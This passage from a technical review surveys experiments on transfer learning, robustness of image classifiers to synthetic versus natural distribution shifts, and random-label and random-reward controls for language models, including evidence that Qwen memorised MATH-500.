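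$$\log\frac{\text{error before the later tasks}}{\text{error after the later tasks}}.$$

A positive value means the later tasks helped. In a simple test, each example was a point on a plane, and its class depended on whether its two coordinates had the same sign, so the axes separated the classes. The second task used the same pattern rotated by a chosen angle, and each task had 100 examples.

Backward transfer fell from about 0.18 near 0 degrees to −0.11 at 45 degrees, then rose to 0.18 again at 90 degrees. If these values are natural logarithms, the error fell by about a sixth near 0 and at 90 degrees, and rose by about 12% at 45 degrees. At 45 degrees, the new boundaries run diagonally and each region between them contains equal shares of the two original classes, so knowing the region doesn't help predict the original class. At 90 degrees, every label is reversed but the boundaries are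 back on the axes, so the regions are as useful as they were at 0 degrees.

Transfer also depended on direction. With 750 examples per task, learning the 45-degree pattern made the method worse at the original one, but learning the original first made it better at the 45-degree pattern. The researchers explain that diagonal boundaries are harder for their decision trees, so additional features could help more with the 45-degree pattern.

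Vogelstein and colleagues split the images of one CIFAR task into two equal halves and rotated the second half. With their method, the benefit hardly changed with the angle, whereas the other methods they tested were more sensitive to it. This result is compatible with the harm that De Silva and colleagues found, because De Silva's rotated photographs outnumbered the upright ones by up to 50 to 1 and shared a single output with them. Vogelstein and colleagues used equal numbers and separate outputs, so the rotated images could not overwhelm the upright ones in the same way.

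### Renaming classes and randomising labels

Vogelstein and colleagues also divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes, with 500 training images per task. When they shuffled the class labels in tasks two to nine, backward transfer to the first task was positive and about the same as without shuffling.

"Shuffled labels" can mean two things. Suppose a task has ten classes, and one of them contains 50 photographs of apples. If the experimenter shuffles the class names, all 50 may receive the label "bicycle", but they still share one label that no other class uses. If the experimenter picks a label at random for each photograph, about five apples end up under each of the ten labels.

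Shuffling the class names keeps the structure of the task, so a network can use the same features and only has to reorder its ten outputs. The lowest achievable error doesn't change. Giving each image its own random label raises that minimum to 90%, as on the random target. Here too, testing an unchanged classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so the experimenter has to train on some of the new labels and test on other images.

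The paper describes permuting class labels within each task, which suggests that the researchers shuffled the class names. But it also calls the labels uninformative, which would be true only if each example got its own random label. If the researchers shuffled the names, the result is easy to explain, because features that separate the ten classes are just as useful after the classes are renamed. Giving each task its own outputs also prevents conflicts between the tasks.

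If each image received its own random label, the result would be more surprising, and the benefit might come simply from having more trees. The researchers checked this possibility with ordinary labels by comparing forests of equal size, and backward transfer remained. Repeating that check with a random label for each image would test whether the later tasks contribute anything besides more trees.

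### Cutting images into shuffled blocks

Rotation leaves shapes intact, so it can't show whether a network reuses shapes or something simpler. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, cut target images 224 pixels wide into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. A single 224-pixel block leaves the image unchanged, 32-pixel blocks keep small parts of objects, and one-pixel blocks keep only the mix of colours.

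The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then on 50,000 target images. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on the target from random weights. The block-shuffled targets were photographs, clip art and quick line drawings from DomainNet, which depicts the same 345 classes in different styles.

On unshuffled clip art, the pre-trained network reached 74.3% accuracy and the network without pre-training reached 57.9%. Both did worse when the images were shuffled in smaller blocks. On photographs and clip art, the pre-trained network's relative advantage (the accuracy gap divided by its own accuracy) also shrank as the blocks became smaller. This is good evidence that it had been reusing shapes, since smaller blocks leave fewer shapes intact.

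On line drawings, the relative advantage did not shrink in this way. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that something other than reused shapes helps there. However, the relative advantage can be misleading when accuracy is low. Accuracies of 2.00% and 1.56% would give a relative advantage of 22%, the same as on unshuffled clip art.

Training speed gave a different result from accuracy. The pre-trained network learned the shuffled images almost as fast as the intact ones, while the network with random starting weights became much slower. The gain in speed began to level off after about 10 epochs of pre-training, but final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about epoch 60.

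Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining speedup to low-level statistics, meaning the distribution of pixel values that shuffling preserves. Their experiment can't rule out a simpler cause, which is that pre-training enlarges the weights. Yu and Guth later found that pre-training on random pixels also speeds up later training, partly for this reason. The noise-source and equal-weight controls described earlier would separate the two explanations.

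The weights provide further evidence of reuse. According to *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022), pre-trained weights stay closer to their starting values during fine-tuning in cases where transfer helps most. With more target data, earlier layers also adapt.

### Invariances learned on random patterns

A network may also reuse its invariance, which is its tolerance of a particular change such as rotation or blur. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, tested whether a network that learns to ignore such a change on one kind of image also ignores it on another.

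One of their sources had random pixels but meaningful labels. Each class had its own fixed random pattern, which the program transformed and pasted onto a random background. This source combined unfamiliar images with a learnable task, which the digits study by Sicilia and colleagues did not do.

To measure sensitivity to a change, the researchers compared the network's internal features $g$ for different images:

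$$\text{sens} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x_1) - g(x_2)\|}{\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - g(x')\|}.$$

The images $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ only in the transformation, while $x$ and $x'$ are any two images from the dataset. A score of 0 means the transformation has no effect on the features, and 1 means it changes them as much as switching to another random image does.

The table gives average scores over 18 types of transformation for networks that learned from random patterns.

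| Test images | Trained with the tested transformation | Trained with another one | Trained with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training patterns | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| New random patterns | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Photographed objects | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because some images make every network less sensitive. On the static patterns used for training, training with the tested transformation lowered the score by 0.53 compared with training without transformations. On CIFAR-10 photographs it lowered the score by 0.11, so some of the invariance carried over from static to photographs, but most of it did not.

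Networks trained on photographed objects did little better on CIFAR-10, with average scores of 0.37 and 0.44. The scores varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.2.

Invariance helps only if the target task doesn't need the information that the network has learned to ignore. In one experiment, researchers pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network to classify the photographs. They then kept its features fixed and trained a new final layer to name the objects. Accuracy was 15%, where chance was 10%. A network trained on the same photographs without pasted objects reached 56%, so learning to ignore the objects left the first network with less useful features than if it had never seen them. The experiment compares two sources, so it doesn't show whether either would beat training on the target alone.

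The benefit of suitable invariances also shrank when the researchers retrained the whole network on more target data.

### What larger models might change

Most of these experiments used small images and small networks. De Silva and colleagues used images 28 to 64 pixels wide, and the CIFAR photographs and pasted objects in the other studies were 32 pixels wide. The ResNet-50 experiments used larger images, but that network is also small by 2026 standards.

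A large pre-trained model could raise or lower the limit. It may need only a few target examples to learn the task, which leaves less variance for source data to reduce, so even a modest shift could make extra source data useless. But the model may also be better at distinguishing upright from rotated images, so a large number of rotated ones would do less harm.

To find out which effect is stronger, an experimenter could repeat the bird and cat test with a large model, using 10, 100 and 1,000 upright photographs and the same range of angles. If the model's pre-training data already included many rotated animals, the rotated source would add little.

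## Does robustness to synthetic shifts predict robustness to natural ones?

Robustness to a synthetic shift predicts robustness to a natural one mainly when both change images in a similar way, as computed blur and real blur do. Models with high ordinary test accuracy tend to do well on almost any test set, shifted or not, so researchers have to account for that accuracy first. Once they do, a model's average score over many corruptions adds little to the prediction.

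### Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

Taori and colleagues separate the two with a measure called effective robustness. They take many standard models, trained without any special method for robustness, and fit a line that predicts accuracy on the shifted test set from accuracy on the ordinary one. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above that line:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

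Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the ordinary accuracy, $\text{acc}_2$ is the accuracy under the shift, and $\beta$ is the prediction. The line is straight only after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a + b\,\log\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Here is a made-up example with $a = -0.55$ and $b = 1$.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
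|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small standard model | 70% | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| Medium standard model | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Large standard model | 90% | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| Medium model after robustness training | 70% | 62% | 57% | +5 points |

The large model loses 6 points under the shift and the small one loses 13, but neither is more robust than its ordinary accuracy predicts. The retrained model lies 5 points above the line, but its accuracy on shifted images is 8 points lower than before retraining. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy on shifted images relative robustness, and they consider a method useful only if it improves both relative robustness and the model's position relative to the line.

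### The comparison of 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with some method for improving robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet training set. The synthetic tests covered computed corruptions, photographs repainted in other styles, and adversarial attacks. There were seven natural shifts:

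- ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.
- ObjectNet, with objects in unusual positions and settings.
- Single frames from two video collections.
- Groups of similar neighbouring frames from the same two collections, where a model has to be right on every frame in the group.
- ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on the first four of these very well. A line fitted to the standard models accounted for practically all the variation in their accuracy on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet and on one set of video frames, and 83% on the other set. Most methods for improving robustness left models close to the line.

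Much larger training sets were the main exception, but the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram photographs reached about 1.5. More data did not always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored −0.2. Training on subsets of ImageNet, some as small as one image in 32, lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on ImageNetV2 unchanged. This suggests that the variety of images matters more than their number, although size might matter only in datasets larger than ImageNet.

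Adversarially trained networks did better on the groups of video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on the other. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the first collection than the networks they were derived from, so the training would have made them worse in practice.

### Correlations by type of shift

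To test whether synthetic robustness predicts natural robustness, Taori and colleagues calculated each model's effective robustness on both kinds of shift. They correlated the two across all models except the standard ones. The table shows some of the results. Those for individual corruptions use the published ImageNet-C files.

| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Groups of video frames | ImageNet-A |
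|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Average of adversarial attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
| Repainted photographs | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.44 | −0.02 |

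The video columns show results for one of the two video collections, and the other gave a similar pattern. No synthetic test predicted all the natural shifts well. Average corruption robustness had a correlation of 0.25 with robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 robustness.

Some of the higher correlations also depend on how the experimenter produces the corruption. When Taori and colleagues applied corruptions in memory instead of using the published, compressed files, the correlation with ObjectNet fell from 0.48 to 0.11 for brightness and from 0.40 to −0.07 for Gaussian blur.

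A high correlation doesn't show that one kind of robustness causes the other. Robustness to brightness changes had one of the highest correlations with robustness on ImageNetV2, but training a network on brightened images gave it no substantial effective robustness there. The negative correlation between robustness to fog and robustness across neighbouring video frames probably isn't causal either. Adversarial training helps with neighbouring frames and hurts under low-frequency changes such as fog, so a group of adversarially trained models can produce the correlation even if the two kinds of robustness are otherwise unrelated.

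Training on altered colour saturation provides a more direct test. A network trained this way lost only 1 point of accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. On groups of video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19. Gu and colleagues had earlier found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under colour changes. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.5, and they think the difference arose partly because the earlier work did not correct for ordinary accuracy.

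### Real blur and artistic renditions

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion about synthetic tests. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes, as a natural counterpart to the synthetic blur in ImageNet-C. Larger models, attention layers, varied image alterations and pre-training on more data all helped on both ImageNet-C and the real blurry photographs.

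Higher ordinary accuracy could explain this agreement, since larger models and more data usually improve that too. But the lowest error on real blur came from combining two training methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, which together hardly change a ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy. AugMix randomly mixes simple alterations, while DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through another network with randomly disturbed weights and signals. Neither uses the ImageNet-C corruptions. This is good evidence that robustness learned from computed alterations can extend to real blur.

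The researchers also tested these methods on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and on photographs of shopfronts. They trained the shopfront models on North American photographs, and one of the test sets came from France. The table gives the error of a ResNet-50 with different training methods.

| Training | Ordinary ImageNet photographs | Renditions | North American shopfronts | French shopfronts |
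|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Repainted photographs | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |

DeepAugment lowered the error on renditions by about 6 points but raised it on French shopfronts by more than 2. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error on renditions by almost 11 points, to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary photographs stayed at about 8%. Altering textures during training can plausibly help a network recognise an embroidered dog, but it can't teach the network what French pharmacies look like.

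A fourth dataset showed clothes at different sizes, from different viewpoints and partly hidden. Models that did better on these shifted images had mostly improved by a similar amount on unshifted ones, so the training methods added little effective robustness.

### Mixes of corruptions chosen for prediction

A corruption suite may predict robustness to natural shifts poorly because it contains too many similar corruptions. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tried to correct this. They measured how much two corruptions overlap by training one network on each and checking how far each network's robustness carried over to the other corruption. They used these scores to sort 40 corruptions into six groups, including blurs, colour distortions and changes of lighting.

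They then drew thousands of random mixes and compared them with five natural shifts, using 21 models. Mixes of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the natural shifts when the corruptions came from two groups, and 0.72 when they came from all six. Mixes with three corruptions from each of the six groups reached 0.75. The older suites ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P had average correlations between 0.65 and 0.70. A mix also predicted better when every group contributed the same number of corruptions.

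The new mixes were better predictors of robustness on ImageNet-A, renditions and sketches, but worse on ImageNetV2, where their correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.86 and 0.92 for the older suites.

These correlations are much higher than those Taori and colleagues found, but Laugros and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy instead of effective robustness. In the made-up example above, the small and large standard models lose 13 and 6 points, but both lie exactly on the line, so neither has any effective robustness. If their losses under corruption follow the same pattern, the two kinds of drop will still correlate strongly.

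Differences in ordinary accuracy could explain part of the correlation. Laugros and colleagues consider their models' ordinary accuracies comparable, which would limit this problem, but the models range from a ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt trained on Instagram photographs. In Taori and colleagues' measurements, such models reach about 70% and 84% on ImageNet. Researchers could recalculate the results with effective robustness to find out how much of the correlation reflects ordinary accuracy.

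### Why the favourable and unfavourable results differ

The studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions do. Taori and colleagues state that their result concerns average scores, and that robustness to a particular synthetic shift could still predict robustness to a particular natural one. The blurry photographs are one such case, since lens blur and computed blur both remove fine detail. ImageNetV2, by contrast, contains ordinary photographs with no obvious corruption for a synthetic test suite to imitate.

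Taori and colleagues also added the renditions to their own tests. The correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to renditions was 0.35 across all their non-standard models, and 0.76 across models with robustness methods other than adversarial training. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of about 10 points on renditions, which is consistent with what Hendrycks and colleagues found for this method on this dataset.

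The same network's advantage over a standard ResNet-50 depended heavily on the choice of target. Under synthetic corruptions, its average accuracy was 58%, compared with 42% for the standard network. On the newly collected photographs of ImageNetV2, its effective robustness was −0.1 points, compared with −0.8, an advantage of less than one point.

### The line between source and target accuracy

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how widely the straight line holds by evaluating more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. Changing a model's settings, the length of its training or the number of source examples usually moved it along the line rather than off it. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in transformed target accuracy that the line accounts for.

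| Source | Target | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with computed fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pre-trained models | 0.881 |
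| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

The linear relationship between source and target accuracy did not hold for tissue slides from a new hospital. Models with about 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new one. High source accuracy is therefore little help in choosing among these models for a new hospital.

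Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why lines occur. Suppose that two equally common classes have averages $-\mu$ and $\mu$, and that the examples vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has the accuracy

$$\text{acc}_1 = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}.$$

Now let the shift multiply the averages by $\alpha$ and the standard deviation by $\gamma$, and also move the averages in a random direction. With thousands of input values, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so this movement hardly affects the classifier. Its new accuracy is approximately

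$$\text{acc}_2 \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}z\right).$$

When the inverse of $\Phi$ is applied to both accuracies, all linear classifiers lie close to one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The argument requires the shift to be unrelated to the classifier's weights. This can fail when an adversary who knows the weights chooses a damaging direction for the shift, or when pre-training data resemble the target and give a model an advantage.

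### Why noise breaks the line

White noise hides faint features first, so it can affect classifiers differently even when they are equally accurate on clean images. Suppose one classifier uses a broad feature with class averages of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Another uses a fine feature with class averages of −0.2 and 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are right 97.7% of the time. After white noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added, the first is right 92% of the time and the second only 58%. If the noise added to each feature instead has the same standard deviation as that feature, both are right 92% of the time.

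Miller and colleagues confirmed this prediction on CIFAR-10. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Accuracy under white noise can therefore help predict errors on grainy photographs, but it helps little with a target such as ImageNetV2, where the faint detail is intact.

Random errors in the target labels have a different effect. Suppose an experimenter redraws a share $q$ of the labels uniformly from ten classes. A model with accuracy $A$ on the correct labels then has an expected accuracy of

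$$(1-q)A + \frac{q}{10}.$$

With $q = 0.2$, accuracies of 90% and 70% become 74% and 58%. The better model still scores higher, but its lead shrinks by a fifth, from 20 points to 16. Effective robustness also shrinks by a fifth if the experimenter fits the line to the new scores. When all the labels are random, the line is flat.

Label errors that follow a pattern can change the ranking of models. On the mislabelled empty wildlife pictures, for example, a model that predicts the species from the location may score higher than one that recognises an empty frame.

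### A test on 172 pairs of datasets

Most of this evidence comes from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, used 36 datasets, including drawings, street scenes, car interiors, satellite images and tissue slides. They fine-tuned networks with nine architectures, all pre-trained on ImageNet, to produce more than 31,000 models, which they tested on 172 pairs of source and target datasets.

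Source and target accuracy followed a clear line for only some of the pairs. In a second group, which included the tissue slides, models with nearly the same source accuracy had very different target accuracies. In a third, every model failed on the target, and in a fourth, the two accuracies were unrelated. Higher source accuracy did not systematically go with lower target accuracy in any pair, so improving source accuracy remained a sensible strategy.

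Wenzel and colleagues also applied 17 corruptions to the source test images. The error on these images correlated strongly with the error on natural targets. But after they used source accuracy to predict target accuracy, the corruption results explained very little of the remaining differences. Results on other natural targets for the same task were much more informative and were the best guide for choosing a model.

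The corruption results predicted target error better when a model was trained on drawings or simulated scenes and tested on real photographs than in the reverse direction. Training with altered images also raised average accuracy on natural targets, especially when source examples were scarce. Training on synthetic alterations can therefore improve a model even where testing on them is a poor way to compare models.

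### Evidence from foundation models

Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, complicate the measurement of effective robustness, because the measure assumes that the ordinary test set represents the training data. Miller and colleagues tested CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, without further training on CIFAR-10. It lay slightly above the usual line for CIFAR-10.2, while fine-tuned ImageNet models lay on the line. CLIP's training data came from neither test set, so it lay above the line partly because it was not specialised in CIFAR-10.

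Taori and colleagues measured up to 29 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions, for models trained on much more data. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with renditions, because Instagram training images include drawings and paintings, which the collectors of ImageNet tried to exclude. Web-trained models may likewise be familiar with the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

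*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that foundation models do well on controlled datasets but are often less effective on real-world ones. In its experiments, pre-training raised a ResNet-50's score from 60.1 to 82.6 on the controlled datasets but only from 52.6 to 67.8 on the real-world ones, so the controlled results alone would have overstated the real-world gain.

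In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), vision transformers ranked differently on natural shifts than on ImageNet-C, where networks trained to imitate another network scored about 71%, one trained from scratch scored 72%, and a fine-tuned one scored 75%. The last two figures each come from a single training run, so the reversal could be due to chance. Letting one of the imitating networks finish its training raised its score by 6 points, more than the difference between the training methods.

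The clearest recent evidence in favour of synthetic tests comes from segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between average performance on synthetic corruptions and on street scenes photographed in bad weather. The synthetic and natural shifts in this study resemble each other, as with blur. But a correlation in average performance is weaker evidence than a correlation in effective robustness.

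Another approach is to choose corruptions that suit the application. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to select corruptions for six fields, repeating the request ten times for each. The selections were stable and agreed with a list of obviously relevant and irrelevant corruptions. This makes the test more plausible for each field, but only a comparison with collected images could show that it predicts errors there.

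On this evidence, the narrow conclusion of 2020 still holds that average robustness to corruptions is a poor substitute for tests on natural shifts, after accounting for ordinary accuracy. The claim that robustness methods hardly help on natural shifts held for most shifts in the original comparison, but it doesn't extend to blur and renditions. The support from 2025 and 2026 is more limited than that from 2020 and 2022. A stronger test would repeat the 204-model comparison on current foundation models whose training data are known.

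### From a synthetic failure to a cause in collected data

A synthetic result supports a claim about the transformation that the experimenter applied, at the strengths tested. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on computed blur, the experimenter can say that this amount of blur causes errors on those images. The result also suggests that blur may cause errors in practice, which the experimenter can test in three steps:

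1. Collect new photographs from the place of use, and ask people to label the objects and rate the blur.
2. Compare the error on blurry and sharp photographs of the same classes, with similar lighting and object sizes.
3. Train a second model on blurred copies of the source images, and test both models on the collected photographs.

If blur is an important cause, the second model should improve mainly on the blurry photographs. A similar improvement on the sharp ones would suggest that the extra training helps in general. The sample also has to be large enough, because with 1,000 photographs and an accuracy near 50%, a gain of one point could easily be due to chance. The network trained on altered saturation shows why the third step matters, since its robustness to the computed change hardly carried over to real video.

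## What do random-label controls show about language models?

Random-label controls show that language models can often answer correctly, and sometimes improve, without any information about which answers are right. The experimenter keeps the inputs, replaces the right answers with random ones, and checks whether the result still holds. If it does, the right answers did not produce it. Researchers have used this check on worked examples in prompts, rewards in reinforcement learning, and probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal state as input.

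### Random labels in worked examples

A language model can pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a prompt may contain 16 film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review for the model to label.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, 2022) tested whether the labels in such examples have to be right. They replaced each label with a random draw from the permitted labels, but still scored the model's answers against the true labels. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets. Random labels usually lowered performance by no more than 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

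Other changes to the examples lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated collection lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most comparisons. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The examples therefore help partly by showing the model the kind of text it will be given and the possible labels. The format matters too, since random English words as labels worked better than no labels.

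These results don't show that a model ignores the pairing of inputs and labels. Suppose a task has two classes, and a model gives the right answer whenever

$$a + b\,(2p - 1) > 0.$$

Here $a$ is the weight of the model's prior knowledge, $b$ is the weight of the examples, and $p$ is the share of examples with the right label. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the sum is 3 for true labels, 1 for random labels and −1 if every label is wrong. This made-up model passes the random-label test even though it gives the examples twice as much weight as its prior knowledge, because random labels cancel out and leave only the prior. Reversing every label is a sharper test because it puts the examples in conflict with the prior.

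*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports a sharper test, in which the example labels in two-class tasks were reversed. Scoring still used the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would score 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with true labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, while the original GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance. Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31%, but versions of PaLM with extra training on instructions did not fall below chance.

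The researchers also replaced the labels "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", so the labels' meaning no longer helped. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. The large models could therefore learn from the examples which label went with which inputs.

### Where newer models stand

Later results mostly confirm that models use the pairing of inputs and labels, but they conflict on small models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all its models, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, could learn reversed labels on tasks such as recognising hate speech. The subtitle of *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), by contrast,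 is "Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels". That paper used sentiment and logical-relation tasks, so the different tasks may explain part of the conflict.

The choice of label words strongly affects small models. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) covers six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. When every example had the same label, accuracy fell to 12% or less. When the labels were varied nonsense words such as "foo", "vex" and "orb", the models gave these words 42–67% of the probability and gave the ordinary label "dog" less than 0.2%. Random labels do little harm partly because they keep the correct label words in the prompt.

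Researchers also use reversed labels to look for knowledge that a model doesn't otherwise show. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) used labelled examples to teach a model to name how its internal activity had been disturbed, either by switching off random units or by adding noise. A model that learns the names only from the examples should learn swapped names equally well. Gemma4-31B showed a weak preference for the correct names, which suggests some prior knowledge too faint to appear without examples.

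The largest models named in these recent tests have about 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading systems of 2026.

### Rewarding answers at random

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the check with a coin toss. Their training method, GRPO, compares each reward $r_i$ with the others for the same question:

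$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 get values of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training raises the probability of the first two answers and lowers the probability of the other two. When a coin toss decides the rewards, a right answer is as likely to lose probability as a wrong one.

The table shows the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark. Its starting accuracy was 49.4%.

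| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, but Llama and OLMo models hardly improved with random rewards, or got worse.

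Shao and colleagues think the training strengthened behaviors the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Of those answers, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28% of the others. After training with random rewards, the share with code rose as high as 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

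Random rewards don't favour any particular behaviour, so the bias must come from somewhere else. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with a limit of 20%. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, so clipping can't restrict its increase because probabilities never exceed 1. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains, though results varied widely between runs.

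Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping explains the gains from random rewards. They calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful, and they also found gains in Llama and QwQ models. In their account, a stronger model benefits because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and official or standardised results. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed text placed around each question, sharply lowers the untrained Qwen model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain only returned the model to its score without the template.

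### Were the test problems in the training data?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 and that random rewards helped it recall the answers. They gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of them and gave the right answer for 53.6%, often when the question itself was in the missing text. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none of the texts. This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500.

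Finding memorisation doesn't prove that it caused the gain, so the researchers also generated new arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems, while random rewards gave only small, unstable gains or none. Results on AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data were collected, are consistent with this. Shao and colleagues found that rewards not based on the right answers changed scores on it by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

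Besides being new, the generated problems are long calculations with many decimal places, unlike those in MATH-500. The reward also gave partial credit for close answers, instead of the usual 0 or 1. A habit that helps a model with competition problems might not help with these, even if no MATH-500 problems had leaked into its training data.

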